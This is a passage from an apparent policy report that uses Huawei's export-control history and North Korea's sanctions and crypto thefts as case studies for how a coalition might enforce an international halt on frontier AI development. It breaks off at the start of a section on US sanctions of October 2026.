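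Canada arrested Meng in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which announced charges against Huawei the next month. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department listed Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates, and in August it added 46 more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) gives the standard for listing as "reasonable cause to believe" that a company acts against American security or foreign policy interests, which does not require a conviction. The committee that runs the list adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so any one member department can keep a company on the list.

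The trial did not open until September 2026. On 24 November a New York jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The court will sentence the company in September 2027, the penalties could reach billions of dollars, and Huawei will appeal (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

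Huawei had been on the Entity List for seven and a half years by the time of the verdict. A halt coalition that waited for a court to convict a developer would act far too late, so it would have to act on suspicion, and some suspicions would not be proved in court. The Commerce Department had cited alleged obstruction of justice among its reasons for listing Huawei, but the jury later acquitted the company of conspiring to obstruct justice.

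### Why the 2019 listing did little

The 2019 listing covered American-made goods, and foreign-made goods if controlled American parts and technology made up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent. American suppliers such as Intel and Qualcomm had to stop shipping those goods or apply for licences, although a temporary licence let existing networks and phones keep working. Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, which hurt their sales in Europe.

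But Huawei already designed its most important processors itself, through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made them. HiSilicon's engineers used American design software, and TSMC's factories used American machines. Neither the software nor the machines end up inside the finished chip, so the chip stayed below the 25 per cent threshold and TSMC kept shipping.

Huawei's revenue rose by 19 per cent in 2019. Sales in China grew by 36 per cent as buyers switched to Huawei phones, which more than made up for weak growth elsewhere. A year after the listing, the U.S. Department of Commerce complained in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that Huawei was still commissioning chips from foreign factories that used American equipment. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross also said that Huawei had stepped up its efforts to replace American technology, but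 that those efforts still depended on it.

### How the 2020 rule reached TSMC

On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department changed the foreign direct product rule so that it applied to the factories. Greenberg Traurig's *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Restrictions Targeting Huawei* gives the example of a chip that a foreign company makes outside the United States. For a Huawei phone processor, the rule worked like this:

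1. HiSilicon designs the processor and sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan.
2. TSMC makes the chip on production lines that include essential American machines, or foreign machines derived from certain American technology.
3. Because the design came from Huawei and the machines are covered, American law treats the finished chip as a controlled item.
4. TSMC knows that the chip is going to Huawei, so it needs an American licence to deliver it.

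TSMC could finish chips that were already in production on 15 May if it delivered them before 14 September. It took no new orders from Huawei.

The May rule covered only chips made to Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still have bought standard processors for its phones from another designer, such as MediaTek in Taiwan. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a second rule, effective on 17 August, extended the control to standard chips if they were going into Huawei's equipment or if a listed Huawei company was a party to the sale. The bureau also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates in 21 countries, many of them cloud computing businesses, because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions.

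The 2019 listing had mainly bound companies that sold American goods, and Huawei could replace many of them. The 2020 rules bound every factory that used American tools, which then included every factory able to make the most advanced chips.

TSMC faced the same kind of choice as the bank in the earlier example. Huawei provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019, but without American machines, spare parts and software TSMC could not have kept any of its advanced factories running. Complying also cost it little, because other customers took the capacity Huawei had used, and its sales rose in both 2020 and 2021. A coalition could expect similar cooperation from chipmakers while chips are scarce, but more resistance if demand collapsed, as it might under a halt.

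### What Huawei lost

The revenue and research figures below come from Huawei's annual reports. The phone figures are rounded, and those from 2020 onward are market researchers' estimates, which differ by several million phones.

| Year | Revenue (billion renminbi) | Phones shipped (million) | Research and development (billion renminbi) | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 206 | 102 | 14% |
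| 2019 | 859 | 240 | 132 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891 | 189 | 142 | 16% |
| 2021 | 637 | 35 | 143 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642 | 30 | 162 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704 | 35 | 165 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862 | 45 | 180 | 21% |

Nearly all of the fall in revenue in 2021 came from the consumer business, mostly phones, where revenue halved. Revenue from telecoms networks fell by only 7 per cent. A phone needs a very advanced chip to compete, while a mobile base station can use an older one, and Huawei needs far fewer chips for base stations than for phones.

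The table overstates the damage to the phone business, because in November 2020 Huawei sold its cheaper brand, Honor, to a group of Chinese buyers. Honor was not on the Entity List, so after the sale it could buy American chips again, and it soon became one of the largest phone makers in China. The sale was a real loss for Huawei, but Honor kept its engineers, designs and shops and continued the same work under its new owners. A listed AI developer could move a research team to a new company in much the same way.

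The new rules also changed some customers' minds. In January 2020 Britain had decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July. Officials said they could no longer vouch for Huawei's equipment if the company had to replace its usual chips.

Huawei spent more on research every year, even in 2022, when its profit fell by 69 per cent. Its employees own the company, so it had no outside shareholders to demand cuts.

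### Stockpiling before a rule takes effect

Huawei had started stockpiling well before the 2020 rules. At the end of 2019 it held 167 billion renminbi of inventory (about $24 billion), 73 per cent more than a year earlier. When the May 2020 rule came, it used the 120-day grace period to get as many finished processors from TSMC as it could.

A simple formula shows how much a warning is worth. Suppose a company can buy *m* times its normal monthly supply during *n* months of warning. When the rule takes effect, it will have

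(*m* − 1) × *n*

months of supply in stock. If Huawei doubled its orders for the 120 days, it would gain four months. If it had been doubling them ever since the first listing, it would have gained sixteen. In practice *m* depends on how much spare capacity the suppliers have. Huawei also made its stock last longer by selling fewer phones.

An AI project would gain more from the same warning, because it can reuse its chips for one training run after another, while a phone maker uses up a chip with every phone it sells. A developer that bought enough chips before a rule took effect might need few more for several years.

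The same thing happened with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States restricted HBM sales to all of China in December 2024, after months of press reports that controls were coming. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last few months before the controls took effect, and assumes that four-fifths went to Huawei. The 13 million stacks were enough for one to two million AI chips. Members of a halt agreement would face the same choice about whether to give warning as Western governments did before they froze Russia's reserves. The fixed penalties that Conjecture and ControlAI propose would give a project plenty of notice.

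### How Huawei recovered

Huawei survived 2021 and 2022 partly because the United States allowed some sales to it. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth about $61 billion for sales to the company, though suppliers do not use the full value of every licence. One licence allowed Qualcomm to sell it processors for older 4G phones. The United States wanted to keep the newest chips from Huawei but was less worried about older ones.

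In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor was made in China by SMIC. SMIC is the country's largest contract chipmaker and had itself been on the Entity List since December 2020. It could not buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the newest type, which print the smallest circuits. Instead it used older machines and exposed each layer of the chip several times, which is slower, costs more and spoils more chips. The result was a 7-nanometre chip, roughly equivalent to what TSMC was making in 2018. Huawei's last processor from TSMC, in 2020, had been a generation ahead, at 5 nanometres.

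The Chinese state paid for some of this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2023 that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in public money for a network of chip plants. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* says that Huawei has also set up a company, SiCarrier, to make chipmaking tools and is expanding its own factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* notes that export controls do not cover all of those factories. New companies can appear faster than officials can list them, as with the traders that supplied Russia.

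Many of Huawei's AI chips still came from TSMC. The Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered them, and TSMC apparently did not know they were for Huawei until a laboratory took apart an Ascend processor in 2024 and found TSMC's silicon inside. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei built up more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, uses two dies, so the stock was enough for more than 1.4 million of them. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, after the silicon had reached Huawei.

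The 2020 rule required a licence only if the manufacturer knew its chips were going to Huawei. This stopped open sales within months, but a front company evaded it by placing a plausible order. A halt coalition would need chipmakers to check who finally installs the processors.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production can look inconsistent because some are in dies and others in finished chips. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in 2025 that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, or about 800,000 chips at two dies each. SemiAnalysis put shipments at about 507,000 chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025.

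The most detailed estimate for 2026 is from Epoch AI, which calculated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support. Its median is 1.5 million chips, which matches Huawei's own expectation as reported by The Wall Street Journal.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
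| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI calculates that the total has the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, and 6 per cent at the top of the range. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

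The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and similar memory bandwidth. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast, though it costs about twice as much. Huawei tries to make up the difference by connecting more chips. It sells a system of 384 and plans one of 8,192 for late 2026, whereas Nvidia links 72 in its standard unit. Huawei's software is also less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete the run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

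SMIC's capacity is no longer the tightest limit on Ascend production. SemiAnalysis calculated that it needed at most 20,000 wafers a month, and conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 a month in 2026. SMIC is still slow, and many of its chips are defective. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished package, against about three months for a comparable chip at TSMC.

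The main bottleneck is HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, after which it would depend on smuggling and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and XMC, that are only starting to produce HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. The table's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM from a supplier it had not named. Without those 240,000 chips, the total for 2026 would drop to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says the new design has twice the data-pin density of the two Korean companies' current chips, but the design will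 not relieve the shortage until someone can manufacture it.

The comparison with Nvidia is somewhat misleading for a halt agreement, because members would care about the absolute amount of computing power, and a company that controls have left far behind its competitors can still far exceed the agreement's limit. If all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 could work together at full speed, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 minutes. Real training is several times less efficient, and half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to run finished models. But Huawei's researchers have already trained a model, Pangu Ultra, on about 8,000 Ascend chips. They reported 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which is about 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten times the limit, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

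### Did the controls hold Huawei back or build it up?

Epoch AI concludes that the controls made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete. It expects the company's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The argument against the controls is that they removed Huawei's foreign competitors from the Chinese market and gave Chinese customers a reason to help improve its products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure. He also says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, while Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang has a commercial interest in the question because Nvidia lost those sales, but Epoch AI accepts part of the argument. Chinese AI companies that have to use Ascend chips report faults and share their methods, and Huawei can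 use both to improve the next generation.

Huawei's position before the rules took effect is strong evidence for the first view. In August 2019 it launched the Ascend 910, made by TSMC, which on paper had about twice the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100. Seven years later, Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia. Huawei was already planning AI chips before it was on any list, so the controls cannot have created its ambition, although they made the work more urgent and brought in more public money.

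Xiaomi, another Chinese phone maker, is not on the Entity List. In 2025 it released a phone processor of its own design, which TSMC made on a 3-nanometre process at least one generation ahead of anything SMIC could offer Huawei. Xiaomi had much less experience designing processors than Huawei, so the most likely reason it had the more advanced manufacturing is that TSMC was allowed to serve it.

Sales in China cannot settle the matter, because buyers there do not have a free choice. The United States restricts what Nvidia can sell, and the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the chips it still allows. Three other kinds of evidence would help more:

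- What Chinese laboratories do when they can get both makes. So far they still choose Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that Huawei's sales depend on protection. If they stayed with Ascend after a relaxation, the claim that the controls had built a lasting competitor would look much stronger.
- Sales in other countries, where neither government chooses for the customer. Washington has made this test harder to run by warning in 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules.
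- Output in 2027, once the stockpile has gone. If Huawei keeps growing on Chinese memory alone, the controls will have delayed it less than Epoch AI's model implies.

The two views also apply to different periods. The controls clearly limit Huawei's production in 2026. The argument about a protected competitor mainly concerns the 2030s, when China may have its own memory industry and Huawei plans to stack processor layers to make up for SMIC's older machines. In Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its present output. A coalition that needed a halt of only a few years might accept that risk, but one that needed a halt of decades would have to plan for a target that had learned to make everything itself.

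### What the United States was trying to achieve

The measures partly succeeded, for a time, in denying Huawei technology and business. The company lost its best chips, most of its foreign phone sales and some of its network customers. The measures achieved very little as coercion. China kept supporting Huawei and put more money into making its own chips. Sisak and Neumeister reported that Chinese officials described the American case as "economic bullying". The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes the company as leading Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency.

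China also put pressure on Canada by detaining two Canadians days after Canada arrested Meng. All three went home in September 2021, and the United States agreed to drop the charges against Meng.

It is unclear what Huawei or China could have done to end the restrictions. President Trump suggested in 2019 that he might ease them as part of a trade agreement, but the US government never published a list of conditions. It did set terms for ZTE, Huawei's main Chinese competitor in telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, after ZTE broke an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American-appointed compliance monitors, and in July the Commerce Department lifted the ban.

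ZTE was easier to pressure than Huawei because it relied on American chips and had fewer of its own. It also knew what it had to do, and China lost money and pride but no important technology when the company complied. A government would find it much harder to let its leading company accept a demand to stop frontier AI development.

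## North Korea, 2005 to 2026: weapons built under near-total sanctions and paid for partly by theft

North Korea has had much less to fall back on than Huawei, which kept its home market, its Chinese banks and the backing of a large state. Since 2017 the UN Security Council has banned nearly everything North Korea used to export, and few foreign banks will knowingly deal with it. It has still built an estimated 60 nuclear warheads, partly with money its hackers stole abroad.

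### Banco Delta Asia

On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury forbid US banks to hold correspondent accounts for a bank it designates this way. The Treasury alleged that Banco Delta Asia had made several multi-million-dollar transfers linked to crime for a North Korean front company, and had also served a drug trafficker.

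At that point the Treasury had only proposed a ban, but depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government put in new managers and froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*, though other sources say $25 million. The US Treasury finalized the ban 18 months later, in March 2007 (*Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia*). Most of the damage was therefore done before American banks were legally required to cut the bank off.

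The sum was small even for North Korea, which exported about $1 billion of goods in 2005. The reaction of other banks hurt more. North Korean clients brought them very little profit (*π* in the earlier comparison was close to zero), so even a slight chance of the same treatment was reason enough to refuse them. American officials visited banks around Asia to warn them of this risk, and later said that about two dozen had reduced or ended their North Korean business. Lawful traders lost their accounts along with the counterfeiters, and some reportedly had to carry cash. Some of the frozen money probably belonged to people close to Kim Jong Il, then the country's leader.

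The political effect was mixed. Four days after the Treasury's announcement, North Korea agreed in principle, at talks with the United States and four other countries, to give up its nuclear weapons. It then stayed away from the talks for more than a year because of the freeze, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. backs release of N. Korea funds*. In October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device. In February 2007 it agreed to shut down the Yongbyon reactor, which made its plutonium, and the United States promised to settle the dispute over the bank.

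Even then, the money was hard to return. In March the US Treasury said it supported releasing the funds, which North Korea had promised to spend on humanitarian and educational purposes, but it kept its ban on the bank. Commercial banks did not want to handle a payment from a bank that the Treasury had just cut off. According to an overview by the National Committee on North Korea (NCNK), some account-holders were reportedly dead, and an investor threatened to sue over about $7 million of the money.

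Central banks had to do the job in the end. A US diplomatic cable of June 2007, which the New Zealand site Scoop published as *Transmittal of Usg Assurances Regarding Banco*, gives the route for about $23 million:

1. Macau's monetary authority sent it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.
2. The New York Fed passed it to Russia's central bank.
3. Russia's central bank paid it into a commercial bank in the Russian Far East, where North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank had an account.

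North Korea shut the reactor in July, but it expelled inspectors in 2009 and later restarted it. Supporters of financial pressure say the United States gave up its best leverage for a temporary shutdown. Critics say the freeze spoiled a promising agreement and helped bring on the first nuclear test. The timing fits both arguments, since North Korea left the talks because of the freeze and came back partly to end it.

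A halt coalition should expect similar trouble when it tries to provide sanctions relief. Its members could scare banks away from an AI developer within a few days, but they could not order those banks to take the developer back as a client. If they had promised to return money to the developer's government, they might need their own central banks to transfer it.

### The resolutions of 2016 and 2017

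The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006. Appleton and Frosini, two scholars of international law, count nine resolutions since then. The early ones dealt mainly with weapons, luxury goods and named companies. After a fourth nuclear test in January 2016, the council moved on to ordinary trade:

- In March 2016, Resolution 2270 told governments to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea and to close its banks' foreign branches. It also restricted exports of coal and iron.
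- In November 2016, Resolution 2321 capped coal exports at about $400 million a year.
- In August 2017, Resolution 2371 banned exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood completely.
- In September 2017, Resolution 2375 banned textile exports and limited sales of refined oil to North Korea.
- In December 2017, Resolution 2397 cut the oil limit to 500,000 barrels a year, banned sales of machinery and vehicles to North Korea, and gave governments two years to send North Korean workers home.

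China, which accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, voted for all five and at first enforced them quite strictly. The table lists recorded exports alongside the weapons tests. The export figures are rounded estimates by South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, and exclude smuggling.

| Year | Recorded exports | Main weapons tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,820 million | Fourth and fifth nuclear tests |
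| 2017 | $1,770 million | Sixth nuclear test; first intercontinental missiles |
| 2018 | $240 million | None |
| 2020 | $90 million | Short-range missiles |
| 2022 | $160 million | More ballistic missiles than in any earlier year |
| 2024 | $360 million | A new solid-fuel intercontinental missile |

North Korea's exports fell by more than 90 per cent in two years, whereas Iran's oil exports had fallen by a little over half. The 2020 figure is low largely because North Korea closed its own border during the pandemic. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018, a surprisingly mild recession for such a loss of trade. North Korea still recorded about $2.6 billion of imports in 2018, more than ten times its exports. It must have paid for the difference with savings, smuggling, wages from workers abroad and stolen money,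 but outsiders can only guess the proportions.

The best evidence that the resolutions hurt is that Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son and successor, was willing to trade an important nuclear site for relief. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon site if the United States agreed to lift the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. President Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its finished weapons and its other enrichment plants.

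### The arsenal in 2026

*World nuclear forces*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and might have enough material for at least 90. The warhead estimate has risen by 10 in a year and by 30 since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). These numbers are uncertain. An appendix to the SIPRI chapter puts the country's highly enriched uranium at between 330 and 1,860 kg at the start of 2025. Some of the apparent growth may come from analysts revising their assumptions, but nobody seems to think the arsenal has stopped growing.

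North Korea has not held a nuclear test since September 2017, just before the last and toughest sanctions. Those sanctions probably do not explain the pause. After launching an intercontinental missile that November, the government declared its nuclear force complete, and China has since discouraged another test. North Korea resumed testing short-range missiles in 2019 and intercontinental ones in 2022.

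### Theft as a source of income

Sanctions can stop a country from earning foreign currency, but it can still steal money, because theft doesn't require customers. North Korean hackers attacked banks first and took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. From 2017 they concentrated on cryptocurrency, digital tokens that people can send to one another without a bank. In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, TRM Labs, an American company that traces such payments, counts 100 thefts between 2017 and October 2026.

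| Year | Total stolen | Largest theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.7 billion | Ronin, about $0.6 billion |
| 2023 | $0.75 billion | Several of $0.1 billion or less |
| 2024 | $1.2 billion | DMM Bitcoin, about $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | Over $2.0 billion | Bybit, about $1.5 billion |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion |

The yearly figures come from different investigators and are not strictly comparable. The 2022 estimate is from the tracing company Chainalysis, and the 2023 figure is from a panel of experts that reported to the Security Council. The 2024 figure is from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that now does the panel's work, as reported in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The 2025 total is from the US State Department, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement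 on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The 2026 total is from TRM Labs.

North Korea's income from theft is very uneven. It stole $643 million in the first half of 2026, mostly in two April attacks on the trading platforms Drift and KelpDAO, according to TRM Labs figures reported by the Thai news site RYT9. In September the exchange Bitget lost $351.6 million, the year's largest theft until then (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*). Without the attack on Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, the total for 2026 would have been about $1 billion, half that of 2025.

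The attribution to North Korea is also firmer for some thefts than for others. The head of Bitget named North Korean hackers as the likely culprits. The FBI blamed the Bybit and Binance thefts on a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and in the Binance case it did so within two days, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026).

Recovery has differed greatly between the two largest thefts. The MSMT found that North Korea had turned everything it took from Bybit into ordinary money, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Companies and officials acted much faster after the Binance theft on 29 October 2026, and TRM Labs reported the next day that they had already frozen nearly $2.7 billion. By 23 November the total frozen, seized or returned had risen only slightly, to just over $2.9 billion, or about 46 per cent of the amount stolen, according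 to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

Much of the frozen money was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for dollars. The issuer can block tokens at an address, much as a New York bank can hold a payment. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can block them until the thief brings them to an exchange or another business that obeys the law. TRM Labs found that the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets without an issuer.

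### How much of the weapons programme theft pays for

Published estimates of the share of North Korea's weapons funding that comes from cybercrime range from about two-fifths to a half. In its last report, in March 2024, the UN panel reported one unnamed government's view that cybercrime paid for 40 per cent of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Anne Neuberger, then a White House official, said in 2023 that it paid for about half of the missile programme. Neither estimate came with a calculation that others could check. The share may not even have a precise meaning, because a government that steals $1 billion can spend it on food and use the tax revenue it saves on missiles.

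The MSMT has a lower estimate, quoted in BeInCrypto's *North Korea cashes out billions in stolen crypto*, that thefts in 2024 came to about a third of the country's foreign currency income. With $1.2 billion stolen, that income would total about $3.6 billion.

North Korea may earn more from other sources than from theft. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, cites an estimate that the country has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. That averages more than $4 billion a year, which exceeds the MSMT's implied total from all sources in 2024. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless Russia pays largely in oil, food and weapons technology, or pays far more in some years than in others.

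North Korea also earns money from workers abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that the government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages, which brought it $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Resolution 2397 required every country to send these workers home by the end of 2019. The MSMT still found them in at least 17 countries, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, some of whom make military drones.

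The Binance theft was worth 22 per cent of North Korea's GDP in 2025. Lee quotes Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics, who thinks this money and closer ties with Russia and China give Kim less reason to compromise over nuclear weapons. In the terms used earlier for Iran, theft reduces the value of sanctions relief because it gives the government another source of income.

### How enforcement weakened

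Until 2022, Russia and China let every major resolution on North Korea pass, though often in a weaker form than the United States wanted. In May of that year they vetoed new sanctions over missile tests. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, and from 2023 it bought large quantities of North Korean shells and missiles, in breach of resolutions it had voted for. It signed a defence treaty with North Korea in June 2024 and received more than 10,000 North Korean soldiers that autumn.

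A panel of experts had investigated sanctions violations since 2009, but the Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia could not lift the existing sanctions on its own, since they have no end date and the other permanent members would veto their removal.

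The Iranian snapback avoided this problem because under its rules a veto restored the sanctions. A halt agreement could similarly let its monitoring body continue until members voted to end it. If the inspectors' mandate expired every year, any state with a veto could block its renewal.

The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up the MSMT in October 2024 to replace the panel. It can use its members' intelligence, and no outside state can veto its reports. Before publishing the labour report, it wrote to 35 countries and gave them a chance to reply. But China and Russia, which host most of the workers the report describes, are not members. The MSMT's findings also lack the Security Council authority that the panel's carried, so a government that dislikes them can dismiss them as the opinion of the United States and ten of its allies.

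Trade has also begun to recover. A human rights group in Seoul reported in June 2026 that exports of banned coal and minerals had rebounded through a shipping network in China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). In October, eleven countries and the EU promised to keep monitoring the sanctions. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that pressure would not change the country's position as a nuclear state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

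### Could stolen money pay for frontier AI?

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs was multiplying by about 2.4 each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, the largest run of 2026 would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion, though spending on AI has since outpaced many forecasts.

That estimate includes the cost of the chips only for the part of their working life that the run uses. A developer that can rent computing, or use its chips for other work afterwards, can count the cost this way, but a state that nobody will rent to has to buy the whole cluster first. In August 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, and American developers planned to open several of about that size in 2026.

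The table compares these sums with what North Korea steals. The 2025 column uses $2 billion a year. The 2026 column uses $4.5 billion, which is that year's total minus the $2.9 billion frozen or recovered from the Binance theft. The chip prices are based on the earlier figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and exclude servers, networks and buildings.

| Purchase | Approximate cost | Theft needed at the 2025 rate | Theft needed at the 2026 rate |
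|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100 chips | $31 million | 6 days | 3 days |
| One frontier training run on rented chips | $0.5–1 billion | 3–6 months | 6–12 weeks |
| 100,000 H100 chips | $3.1 billion | 19 months | 8 months |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | $50–60 billion | 25–30 years | 11–13 years |

The actual times would be longer, because launderers take a share, smugglers charge more than the list price and North Korea has other uses for the money. Even so, theft on this scale could pay for a frontier training run if someone rented North Korea the computing, though it could not pay for a frontier cluster soon enough to be useful.

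The first row is more worrying for a halt. A thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days at full speed, or a month at realistic efficiency. The resulting model would be far behind the frontier, but training it would breach the limit, and North Korea could steal enough money in a week to buy the chips. To stop projects near the limit, a coalition would have to rely almost entirely on controlling the chips.

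North Korea still has to get its stolen money to a seller. It can buy most things that have many sellers, such as cables, cooling equipment, ordinary servers and the services of foreign engineers, and Dawn reports that it already uses cryptocurrency to trade in raw materials and weapons. It can also get small numbers of chips fairly easily. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, found more than 290 foreign electronic components, most of them less than three years old, in a North Korean missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv in January 2024.

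A gigawatt data centre needs several hundred thousand of the newest processors, plus matching memory and network equipment. The few companies that make them have more orders than they can fill, and a buyer on that scale would be very hard to hide. Running the data centre continuously would also take about a third of the electricity North Korea generates, which South Korean estimates put at about 25 terawatt-hours a year.

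Rented computing is the main exception. A front company could pay for it with laundered money, and the data centre's owner might not know who the customer was. Sanctions on North Korea's own banks would not affect the payment, so members would have to rely on data centres to identify their customers.

The nuclear programme had advantages that a new AI project would lack. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, and North Korea started its own plutonium reactor at Yongbyon in 1986. It mines uranium at home, and it got centrifuge technology from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network years before the first UN sanctions. By 2006, North Korea therefore had most of the knowledge and materials it needed. The sanctions came too late to deny it a bomb, so its success is only weak evidence that sanctions would fail against a non-member that still has to import its chips.

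North Korea is a closer comparison for a non-member that already has a large cluster when the halt begins. Plutonium from the 1990s still works in a warhead. Old AI chips normally lose much of their value within a few years because competitors buy better ones, but under a halt the members would have stopped competing. An ageing cluster would stay useful for as long as its owner could keep enough chips running.

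## United States measures against Chinese AI developers and their suppliers, 2025 to 2026

The United States used sanctions and trade blacklists against Chinese AI companies in 2025 and 2026 to punish the theft of trade secrets, keep restricted chips out of China and protect its lead over a rival, not to halt AI development. The measures are still relevant to a halt agreement because they show how asset freezes, listings and threats affect companies that build AI models or supply those that do. The government penalised a small start-up, its investor and several suppliers in Southeast Asia, but chose not to penalise some much more important companies.

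### The sanctions of 19 October 2026

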